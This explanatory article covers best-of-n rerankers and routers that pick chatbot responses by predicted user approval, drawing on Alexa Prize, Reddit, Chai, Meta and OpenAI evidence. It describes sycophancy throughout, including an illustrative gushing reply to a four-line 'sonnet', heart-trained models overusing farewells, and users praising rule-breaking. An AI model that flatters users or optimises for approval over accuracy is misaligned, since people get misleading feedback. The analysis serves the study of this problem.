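# Choosing among AI responses by predicted user approval: rerankers and best-of-n selection

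## How does a system choose among candidate responses?

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes several responses to the same message, a second model scores each one, and the system shows the user the response with the highest score. For a mathematics question, the score may measure whether the answer is right. In many conversations no such check exists, and developers may instead score a response by how much they expect the user to like it, using a model trained on thumbs up or down, ratings, votes between responses or records of who came back the next day. People often like accurate and useful answers, but they can also like hearing that they are right and that their work is good, so a system that selects for approval may select for flattery.

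### Drawing n candidates and returning one

The procedure works because a language model has no single answer to a prompt. It composes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one at random in line with those probabilities, and the process repeats until the response ends. One early pick can change everything after it: a comment on a poem that opens with "Lovely" will probably go on differently from one that opens with "Although". *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) accordingly describes a language model as a mapping from a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. Best-of-n selection draws from that distribution several times:

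1. The model writes n responses to the prompt, each independently of the others.
2. The scorer gives each response a number.
3. The system returns the response with the highest number and discards the rest.

In symbols, for a prompt x, responses y₁ to yₙ and a scorer r, the system returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_i)$$

The n responses form the candidate pool. The base model writes them, and the reranker orders them and passes on the top one.

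Selection does not change the base model's weights. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method needs no extra training and that developers can add it to almost any model. It does require more computation, since sixteen candidates take about sixteen times as much generated text as one. With a single candidate (n = 1), the scorer has no effect. With more candidates, the top score rises on average, so the best of sixteen will on average score higher than the best of four. The number n therefore sets the selection strength, meaning how strongly the choice favours high scores.

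A reranker can only return responses that the base model wrote. If every candidate flatters the user, the user gets flattery, whichever scorer the developers chose. The reranker returns the highest-scoring candidate whether it leads by 0.01 or by 5.

Some scorers output no number and only pick the better of two responses. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives a simple way to choose among n candidates with such a scorer. The system shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next candidate until one response is left, which takes n − 1 comparisons.

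### Three kinds of approval scorer

An approval scorer predicts how users or raters will react to a response. Developers can build one from comparisons, reactions to single responses, or written instructions.

With comparisons, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model (some papers call it a preference model), which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. The raters never gave a number, so the training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

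$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The formula subtracts B's score from A's, and the S-shaped function σ turns the difference into the probability that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, a lead of 2 gives 88, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The weights change most for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, and hardly at all for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

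The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore changes nothing, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. This does no harm in best-of-n selection, which only compares responses to the same prompt. A more serious limit is that a comparison records which response won but not why. A rater who chose a response for its accuracy and a rater who chose it for its compliments produce the same data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy because it has to infer a single number from many such comparisons.

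Users of a working chatbot seldom see two responses side by side, but they do leave user signals, or recorded reactions such as a thumb, a heart, a further message or a return visit. Developers can train a classifier on these signals, one response at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained at Meta on heart reactions. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest message, the response, and a label of 1 if the user added a heart or 0 if not. The researchers replaced the usual output layer of a small language model with a classification layer and trained the model to estimate the probability of a heart. A classifier for thumbs-up works the same way.

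The labels are a rough measure of approval. A response that a user enjoyed but did not react to is labelled 0. A 1 may reflect the conversation as much as the response, since some topics attract hearts whatever the chatbot writes. Hearts are also rare, at about one message in a thousand, so Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10 per cent. This inflates the predictions, so a predicted 50 per cent works out to a real chance of just under 1 per cent. The inflation alone would not change the order of the candidates, which is all a reranker uses.

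An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt, often with a written rubric, to grade or compare responses, and it needs no data on user reactions. The rubric alone determines whether a judge scores approval or checks accuracy, and the difference is easy to miss when writing one. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The request did not mention flattery, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". For their own measurements, they instead prompted a judge to label each of the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and then place the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

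### One poem, four candidates

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I wrote this sonnet last night and I love it. Should I send it to a magazine?" The poem reads, in full:

> My love for you is like the sea;
> It stretches to eternity.
> The stars above are shining bright;
> I think about you day and night.

The poem's metre is regular, but its images are stock and it has only four lines, while a sonnet has fourteen. The base model generates four candidate responses. Two scorers grade them from 0 to 10. One is a reward model trained on raters' choices, and the other is an LLM judge whose rubric rewards accurate and complete feedback. The scores are invented for illustration.

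| Candidate | Response | Approval score | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | "Don't send it. It isn't a sonnet, and every image in it is a cliché." | −0.4 | 7 |
| Tactful | "The metre is steady and the feeling comes through. It has four lines where a sonnet has fourteen, and editors see the sea and the stars very often. I'd add something only you could have noticed before sending it." | 0.9 | 9 |
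| Warm | "What a heartfelt sonnet! The sea and the stars give it a timeless feel. A magazine might well like it." | 1.5 | 3 |
| Gushing | "This sonnet is breathtaking. You have a rare gift, and any magazine will take it at once." | 1.9 | 0 |

A system that selects by predicted approval will choose the gushing response, while one that selects by accuracy will choose the tactful one. The tactful response scores higher on accuracy than the frank one because it also reports what the poem does well, and harshness alone doesn't raise the score.

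Selection uses only the ranking of the approval scores and ignores the size of the gaps between them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.4 between the gushing and the warm response means that 60 per cent of raters would pick the gushing one. It would beat the tactful response with 73 per cent of raters. A sizeable minority would rather have had the honest answer, but the system always takes the highest score, so it shows the gushing response every time this pool comes up.

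This can happen even when the scorer works correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer which ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection, but "correctly" is relative to what the scorer is supposed to measure. If most users like the gushing response best, a perfect approval scorer will put it first, and the fault is a bias that users have and the scorer accurately predicts. If users would have preferred the tactful response, the high score for gushing is a scorer error. The score alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Better data on what users like can correct a scorer error, but it will only make the scorer reproduce a user bias more faithfully.

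Researchers and developers have used requests like this to define good feedback. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to comment on poems, with and without a line such as "I really like the poem". They reasoned that a text's quality depends only on its content. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a similar case in which a user asks about a haiku that does not follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The reply OpenAI approves praises parts of the poem, suggests an improvement and mentions the pattern. The reply it rejects is pleasant throughout, and no more gushing than the warm candidate above, but it does not mention the pattern.

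### When agreement counts as sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues use the word sycophancy for a model that seeks human approval "in unwanted ways", but this wording doesn't specify which ways are unwanted. Agreement alone isn't enough to make a response sycophantic, because a model should agree with a user who says that the Earth orbits the Sun, and nobody has grounds to correct a user's love of a poem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only "inappropriate agreement" as sycophancy, in which a response goes along with what users assert, want or think of themselves when it should correct them, add a caveat or push back. They also recognise the opposite fault, in which a model strongly challenges a valid claim.

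Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy includes beyond plain falsehood. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider only responses that endorse a false belief signalled by the prompt. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, require no factual error. They count a response as sycophantic if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image, and the response shifts towards it in a way that makes the response a less reliable guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a needed correction. Friendliness alone does not meet this test, so the tactful candidate, which opens kindly, is not sycophantic, while the warm one is, mainly because of what it omits. The narrow definition is easier to measure, but it would miss most of what is wrong with feedback on a poem. The wider one catches omission and overpraise but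 requires more judgement calls.

Sycophancy here means agreeing with or praising the user when the facts or the quality of the work do not warrant it. The gushing response does both and also sounds far more certain than anyone could be, though these faults can occur separately.

Agreeing with a false claim is the easiest fault to identify. The gushing response calls four lines a sonnet because the user did. Shapira and colleagues exclude mistakes that a model would make even if the prompt gave no hint of the user's opinion. Those mistakes show a lack of knowledge. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list clearer guidance on false premises among the changes to the Model Spec of 18 August 2026.

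In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measure excess praise as the praise a response gives minus the praise the situation warrants, and count negative results as zero. The warranted amount rises with the quality of the work relative to what is expected of that person, so an enthusiastic reply is warranted when a five-year-old gets a simple sum right but not when an engineer does. Praise is also separate from agreement, since a response could tell a user that their poem isn't a sonnet and still call them a genius. An earlier paper, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), counted all exaggerated praise of the user without considering whether any of it was deserved. That method is simpler to apply, but it would treat the child and the engineer alike.

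Unfounded confidence shows partly in the wording. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) classes "might" and "possibly" as markers of a hedged tone, and "definitely" and "without doubt" as markers of a confident one. An LLM judge can also score tone, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for this, with a scale from 0 for hesitant language to 1 for language that leaves no room for doubt. A high score is not a fault when the answer is right. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer last, below giving no answer. Unfounded confidence is most closely connected to sycophancy in what Bhattacharjee and colleagues call certainty matching, where a response takes on the user's level of certainty regardless of the evidence. A confident error in reply to a neutral question is not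 sycophantic under the test of Li and colleagues, because the user gave no cue. It still matters for approval scorers, since a reader who cannot check an answer may judge it by how sure it sounds.

False agreement, excess praise and unfounded confidence all occur at n = 1, when no scorer is involved. Suppose the base model praises the user excessively in one response out of twenty. A pool of four then contains at least one such response about 19 per cent of the time, and a pool of sixty-four about 96 per cent of the time. A larger pool is also more likely to contain an unusually tactful and accurate response, so the scorer has more of both kinds to choose from. As n grows, do users see more of these faults or fewer?

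## Where have rerankers trained on user reactions been used?

Developers have tested rerankers trained on user reactions since at least 2017, first with people using Amazon's voice assistant and later in a chat app with millions of daily users. The published tests show how selection by predicted approval changes users' ratings, how long they talk and whether they come back. None measured flattery, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether a larger candidate pool produces more of it.

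### The Alexa Prize socialbots

In 2017 Amazon ran the first Alexa Prize, a university competition to build socialbots that could chat by voice about popular topics for twenty minutes. A user who said "Alexa, let's chat" got one of fifteen bots, without knowing which, and could rate the conversation from one to five at the end. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 40,000 hours of conversation over the six months the bots were public.

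Many of the bots chose each reply from a pool of candidates produced by separate programs, rather than by n draws from one language model. MILABOT, the entry from Montreal, had 22 such programs. When a user said that they had two rabbits, the candidates included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", a fact about male rabbits, "bye doggie" and a question about love at first sight. With a pool like this, a ranker mostly has to avoid nonsense and seldom has to decide between a tactful reply and a gushing one.

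*An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes the clearest early example of an approval scorer, which was part of Alana, Heriot-Watt University's entry. If one of Alana's priority programs, such as the quiz game or the weather service, produced a reply, the system always used it. Otherwise, the ranker chose among the other programs' replies. The first version of the ranker was a formula with hand-set weights. It rewarded replies that repeated names the user had mentioned, asked a question or sounded positive, and it penalised repetition and stock phrases such as "I don't know".

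The team then trained a second version on user ratings. Users rated whole conversations, so the researchers labelled every reply from a conversation rated 4 or 5 as good and every reply from one rated 1 or 2 as bad. This mislabelled weak replies in good conversations and good replies in weak ones. They collected 60,000 training instances in a month and fitted a linear classifier to the words of the reply and the preceding turns, and the name of the program that wrote the reply. On 7,000 later instances, the classifier assigned the right label 69.4 per cent of the time.

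Real users gave Alana an average rating of 3.28 over 272 conversations with the trained ranker and 3.26 over 191 with the hand-written formula. Papaioannou and colleagues read this as evidence that training on customer feedback improves the system, but they report no significance test, and the difference is too small to support the claim. The MILABOT team's tests were of similar size, with about two hundred ratings per version, and their averages had a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction, ten times the difference between Alana's two rankers.

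MILABOT's results are no clearer. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) wanted to score replies by their effect on the rest of the conversation. In their example, a user wants to talk about politics. A joke may please the user for one turn and then disappoint them when the bot cannot follow it up, while a short news item may please them less at first but lead to a better conversation. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train one version on just over five thousand rated conversations, raising the probability of choices that came before high final ratings.

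In the first live test, the version trained on user ratings had an average rating of 2.86, the same as a simple rule that used one program's reply if available and otherwise another's. Its conversations were the longest of the six versions, at about 37.5 utterances against 31.8 for the simple rule, though the margins of error overlap. A version closer to an ordinary approval scorer, adjusted to match predictions of the user's final rating, came last with 2.74. The highest-rated version, at 3.15, was trained in simulated conversations, with a reward based on crowd workers' judgements of whether a reply was appropriate. In a second test, the version trained on user ratings scored higher than the one trained in simulation, 3.06 to 2.92, and in a third the two were almost level.

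These results were weak partly because a single rating is a poor label for a single reply. Averages over many conversations were much more dependable. Ram and colleagues had Amazon employees judge the same fifteen bots for coherence and engagement, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.93 with the ranking from public ratings. But a ranker has to distinguish between replies within a conversation, not just between bots.

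The Heriot-Watt group then asked whether it needed ratings at all. Users rated fewer than half of the conversations. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) trained two versions of a small neural network to score replies. One learned from ratings, as before. The other used conversation length, which is available for every conversation, and counted replies from long conversations as good and replies from short ones as bad.

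To compare the two, they collected 24,982 replies that users had answered with remarks such as "that was interesting", and paired each with a random reply from elsewhere in the data. With 500,000 training examples, the version trained on ratings picked the well-received reply 84.7 per cent of the time and the version trained on length 82.4 per cent. The hand-written formula picked it 47.8 per cent of the time, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Because unrated conversations also have a length, the researchers could train the length version on as many as a million examples, and its accuracy reached 87 per cent.

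This test is easier than reranking, since a random reply is usually off the topic and a real candidate usually isn't. The evidence that conversation length measures approval is also weaker than it looks. Length had a correlation of only 0.11 with ratings. Shalyminov and colleagues put more weight on its correlation of 0.67 with the number of turns in which users said something positive. But length also had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of negative turns, and a longer conversation has more room for both. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Shalyminov, 2020) reports that Alana used a neural ranker and took third place in both 2017 and 2018. The comparison between ratings and length was offline, though, so it does not show which of the two would have pleased live users more.

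### Votes and replies on Reddit

Researchers without a chatbot audience can find large numbers of reactions on public forums. Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research used comments from Reddit, where users can vote each comment up or down, to build a set of scorers called DialogRPT, described in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020). One scorer predicts a comment's votes, another the number of direct replies, and another how long the exchange continues after it.

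Raw counts would have been misleading because early comments and comments in busy threads get more votes regardless of content. The researchers therefore compared only comments that answered the same post within an hour of each other, and kept a pair only if one comment had clearly more votes or replies. The full training set had 133 million pairs, including some that paired human comments with random or machine-written ones. The training rule is the Bradley–Terry formula in different notation, with Reddit users instead of hired raters.

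On new pairs of comments, the scorers picked the one with more votes 68.3 per cent of the time and the one with more direct replies 75.2 per cent of the time. A scorer that used only comment length reached 53.1 and 59.5 per cent.

DialogRPT does not reward simple praise. Comments with words such as "awesome", "amazing" and "nice" tended to attract fewer replies, and "awesome" was also typical of comments with few votes. Among the answers to an example message, "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), "Me too!" got the lowest score on all three measures, while an offer of a free textbook got the highest predicted vote score, 0.61 against 0.17. This is probably because most votes on Reddit come from bystanders. Agreement may please the person who wrote the message, but it offers other readers little. In a private chat, the person who receives the response gives the thumb or heart, so a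 scorer trained on those signals may well have a different bias. The word counts also don't show how voters treat a comment that agrees with a forum's prevailing opinion.

Reactions to human comments only partly predicted which machine-written responses people preferred. Gao and colleagues showed people pairs of machine-written responses and asked which they would rather send or receive. A weighted mix of the three reaction scorers predicted the choice 62.9 per cent of the time. Adding a scorer for how human a response sounded raised accuracy to 79.2 per cent. In the fitted mix, predicted votes had a weight of 1.0 and predicted direct replies a weight of −0.5. So with the other scores held equal, people liked a response less if the model predicted that it would draw many replies. A scorer that treats all engagement as approval would overrate such responses, which would be an error in the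 scorer rather than a bias that users share.

Proto, an entry in a later Alexa Prize, used part of DialogRPT in conversations with real users (Saha, Das and colleagues, 2021). It included only the scorer for human-sounding responses, not those for votes and replies, so its results cannot show how well Reddit reactions work in a live reranker. The team found that ratings rose with conversation length up to a point and then fell, which they attributed to repeated themes.

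### Chai Research's tests with live users

The best-documented deployment comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. They had trained it further on novels and other literature after finding that ordinary dialogue data made its responses bland. For each user message, the model generated four responses, and the app sent the one that a reward model scored highest.

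The reward models were versions of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They learned from a collection of 50 million partial conversations on the app, each ending with a chatbot response. No rater labelled anything. The researchers took the labels from what users did next:

- **Continuation:** a response counted as good if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages. A threshold of two worked better than one, and higher thresholds brought no further gain.
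- **No regeneration:** a response counted as good if the user did not press the button that asks for a new one.
- **Both:** a response had to pass both tests.
- **Stars:** a response counted as good if it received at least two, three or four stars out of four. The app asked for a rating on 5 per cent of responses.

The researchers then ran A/B tests, in which some users got the reranker and others got the same chatbot without it. Short tests ran for at least twelve hours and compared the average number of messages that users sent in a conversation. Longer tests put new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for thirty days. The measure there was day-30 retention, the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Chai reports it as a change relative to the control group. A later Chai paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), writes the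 comparison as a ratio of the two retention rates on day k:

$$q(k) = \frac{R_{\text{test}}(k)}{R_{\text{control}}(k)}$$

A 30 per cent gain means this ratio is 1.3. If 10 in 100 users of the plain chatbot were still active, 13 in 100 would be active with the reranker. The 10 is hypothetical because the study reports only relative changes.

One thirty-day test compared three of the labels, using reward models of the same size:

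| Label used to train the reward model | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No regeneration | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three rerankers kept more users than the plain chatbot, and the gain grew over the thirty days. The reranker trained on the continuation label lengthened conversations most but kept the fewest users of the three. The retention figures, with margins of error of about 4.5 points, are precise enough to distinguish this reranker from the other two, but not to show that the combined label works better than the no-regeneration label.

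Irvine and colleagues expected the continuation label to do best on conversation length, since it measures length more directly. They do not explain why it did worse on retention. One possibility is that a response can keep a user talking for a few more messages, perhaps by ending on a question, without giving them a reason to return the next day. A request for a new response is a direct sign that the user disliked something. A company that tracked only conversation length would have chosen the continuation label and kept fewer users than it could have. Two accurate predictions of user behaviour selected different responses, so "what users like" covers more than one quantity.

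Star ratings were weaker training labels. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 8.7 and 9.8 per cent. The model that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2 per cent, with a margin of error twice that size. Users had given four stars to 84 per cent of the responses they rated, so the top rating carried little information. The researchers concluded that avoiding bad responses mattered more than finding outstanding ones.

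Choosing from more candidates also lengthened conversations. They were another 6.9 per cent longer with eight candidates than with four, and about 13.6 per cent longer with sixteen than with four. Within this range, stronger selection did not backfire on conversation length, the measure the reward model was meant to improve. The study gives no retention figures for eight or sixteen candidates, and the preprint has an unfilled "X" in place of the margin of error for sixteen.

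Longer waits, however, shortened conversations, by 3.0 per cent when the researchers added an artificial delay of one second and by 6.1 per cent when they added two. On these figures, about two seconds of extra waiting would cancel the gain from doubling the pool to eight. Chai kept n at four as a compromise between response quality, waiting time and computing cost.

Improving the reward model was a more efficient way to lengthen conversations than enlarging the pool of candidate responses. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added only 5. The gain reached about 50 per cent with 24 million training examples and n still at four. The reward model added about as much when applied to a different version of GPT-J that another group had trained. More data made the reward model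 better at predicting what users would do, so if users stay longer with a chatbot that flatters them, the same data would make it better at identifying flattering responses.

The study cannot show whether that happened, because it measured neither honesty nor flattery. Irvine and colleagues treat engagement and entertainment as the purpose of a social chatbot, and they chose their measures accordingly. Users may have stayed because the selected responses were better written, more coherent or more in character, or because the characters agreed with them more. All of these would produce the same figures. Many conversations on the app are also fiction, where a character's false statement is not an error in the way a false answer to a medical question would be.

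The researchers also left conversations of more than 100 messages out of the averages, because a few on the app are extremely long (about one in a thousand runs past 5,000 messages) and would make the average unstable. This is statistically sound, but the length figures would largely exclude any effect on the people who talk to the chatbot most.

Chai continued to judge its chatbots this way. *Blending Is All You Need* calls retention the industry standard and user engagement the main objective. At Meta, Han and colleagues used their predictor of heart reactions as a reward in training rather than in a reranker.

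### Routers that choose a model

A router reads the user's message and decides which of several models will answer. Unlike a reranker, it chooses before any response is written, so it can't compare a frank response with a gushing one. But if it is trained on user preferences, it can learn which model people like best for each kind of message, and send personal questions to the more agreeable model.

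The best-known case is ChatGPT's router. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the router sent most messages to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred a response and how often the answer was measurably correct. The first two signals come from users, and the third acts as a check on them. The description doesn't specify the weight of each signal, and a router that gives most weight to correctness would behave very differently from one that gives most weight to preference.

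Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed the router for GPT-5's disappointing performance in the days after the launch, and that many users had expected a single model rather than a network of stronger and weaker ones.

Four months later, OpenAI ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for most users. The change applied to the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, according to a release note of 11 December 2025 quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Users on those plans then got the fast model unless they asked for the reasoning model.

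Gizmodo presents the change as a way to save money, while *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) attributes it to user behaviour. By its account, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, but the number of daily active users suffered because people preferred a quick answer to a better one. Both explanations may be true, since reasoning models cost more to run. If the second is right, the episode is consistent with Chai's finding on delays, and it shows that return visits can shape what users see even without a reranker, because a company can track them and change the product by hand.

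Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, but it became less prominent. In March 2026 OpenAI simplified the menu for paid plans to a choice between fast, reasoning and professional models. Automatic switching moved to an optional setting behind a "Configure" button, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI also let Enterprise customers make a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the default for automatic routing. Later that year it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to set how much thought goes into an answer. By October 2026 the model for ordinary chats depended mainly on the subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* assign GPT-6 Sol to the main paid plans and GPT-6 Luna to the free and Go plans, and that month's entries mention no router trained on preferences. Automatic switching may still exist in some form, but OpenAI has not made public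 whether it still learns from users' preferences.

### How little companies disclose

Companies have published very little about how they choose among responses. The exception is Chai, which released its models, its code and the anonymised conversations behind its study, and reported tests that did not favour its first choice of label. But the study dates from 2023 and concerns a chatbot far weaker than current ones. University teams in the Alexa Prize also published their methods in detail, but their systems are even older.

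OpenAI's account of its router is more typical. The company named some of the training signals but not their weights, and it reported no test of how the router changed the answers people received. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news article on the launch, lists the router's architecture and training methods among the things OpenAI did not disclose. The introduction to the system card also mentions a version of GPT-5 for Pro users that relies on "parallel test time compute", which usually means that a model makes several attempts at the same time. It does not explain how the system gets from those attempts to a single answer. The method could be a vote, a correctness checker or a reward model trained on human preferences, and these would have quite different effects on flattery.

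Users cannot tell from the responses whether a chatbot uses a reranker. A reranker returns text that the base model could have written at n = 1, so a single response doesn't show whether it was selected. Someone who sent the same message hundreds of times could measure how often the chatbot flatters, but they would also need the discarded candidates, which only the company has, to know whether selection was responsible. If a company doesn't mention a reranker, that is therefore no evidence that it doesn't use one, and the available documents contain too little information to estimate how many commercial chatbots select responses by predicted approval.

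## What do thumbs, ratings and return visits measure?

A thumbs-up records that one person pressed a button at one moment. To train an approval scorer, developers turn that record into a label on a particular response, which loses information. Most users never react, and those who do are not typical. Many reactions also concern the whole conversation rather than the labeled response.

### Few users react, and they are not typical

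Users give hearts to about one in a thousand messages from Meta's chatbot, which is an extreme case, but written reactions are scarce too. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. About 82 per cent expressed no view of the previous response, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) attribute the shortage of good feedback to four barriers, including the difficulty of verifying an answer.

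Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of getting a rating depends on the quality the rating is supposed to measure. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that thumbs are a clear case, since people react when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. They cite a deployed system where 34 per cent of the feedback was positive but the corrected estimate of satisfactory responses was 83 per cent. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users reacted between nine and ten times as often as satisfied ones. The 83 per cent comes from a statistical correction described in Morandi and Viswanathan's own earlier filing, so it is not an independent check.

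Their simulation is more informative. They used a public dataset, treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality, and simulated users who reacted more to some topics and to bad answers. The plain average of the simulated thumbs missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed rough outside information about how often users give a thumbs-up and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. Without that information, the error was still 22 to 33 points. A good system whose unhappy users complain a lot can produce the same thumbs as a poor system whose users react evenly.

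A wrong average does no harm to a reranker, which only needs the right order. The order goes wrong when some kinds of response draw more reactions than others from equally satisfied users. If only satisfied users add hearts, the chance of a heart is a product:

$$P(\text{heart} \mid x, y) = P(\text{satisfied} \mid x, y) \times P(\text{heart} \mid \text{satisfied}, x, y)$$

Suppose the tactful response to the sonnet satisfies 80 per cent of users and the gushing response satisfies 60 per cent. One in a thousand satisfied users adds a heart to the tactful response, and two in a thousand add one to the gushing response. The gushing response then gets 1.2 hearts per thousand users and the tactful one gets 0.8. A scorer that predicted hearts perfectly would rank the gushing response first even though it satisfied fewer users, and collecting more hearts would not correct this error.

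Users also sometimes praise a model for doing what it should have refused. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared prompts that led to praise with random prompts in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people test models against each other. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read the praised responses, they found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its rules and used praise to encourage it. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise were also the best written on average.

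Complaints have the opposite problem, because users complain about refusals that were right. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such complaints in a training set of 186,000 labels, or about 0.3 per cent. Without the correction, their smaller scorer usually rated compliance above refusal. Its accuracy fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent on test pairs where a refusal was right, and rose from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent on pairs where the model should have helped.

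### What Meta's heart scorer learned

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts best predicted whether people came back. They fitted a logistic regression to data on new users to predict whether each person was active between 8 and 14 days later, controlling for factors including the number of prompts sent on the first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of returning. The same rise in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7 per cent lower odds.

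These effects are small. If 20 per cent of users would otherwise return, 8 per cent higher odds means 21.3 per cent return. Ten points is also a large increase for such a rare reaction, roughly the difference between no hearts and one heart in ten messages. The figures are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may both add hearts and come back, so the regression does not show that responses that get hearts make users more likely to return.

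The scorer's training set had a million examples. Han and colleagues read the ones with hearts and found encouraging messages, friendly endings to conversations, and factual answers that users took to be correct. The scorer's top-scoring responses were often warm or empathetic messages or farewells, but it was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones. They concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also sometimes penalised valid refusals, and filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped.

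To see what the scorer rewards, the researchers used it to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of the model differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
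| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain is well established, with a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points. It is a rise from 1 heart per thousand messages to 1.28. The 9.7 per cent gain has the same margin, so its interval only just excludes zero. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the emotional uses that already received most hearts in the training data. Responses became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

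The heart-trained version with the higher weight also overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and answered a user who typed gibberish with one farewell after another. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often add one as a pleasant conversation ends. The scorer correctly linked farewells with hearts, but an early farewell doesn't make a conversation pleasant. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues did not measure undeserved praise or agreement with false claims, so their results show a shift towards warmth but only suggest one towards sycophancy.

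### Ranking model versions and ranking responses

The best evidence for the heart scorer is a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores for different versions of the chatbot and the changes in the rate of hearts measured in live tests. Han and colleagues used ten earlier versions, none trained directly on hearts, and averaged the scores of each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts. A company can use such a scorer to decide whether to release a new version. A reranker, however, has to order several responses to one prompt, and the correlation is little evidence that the scorer can do this well.

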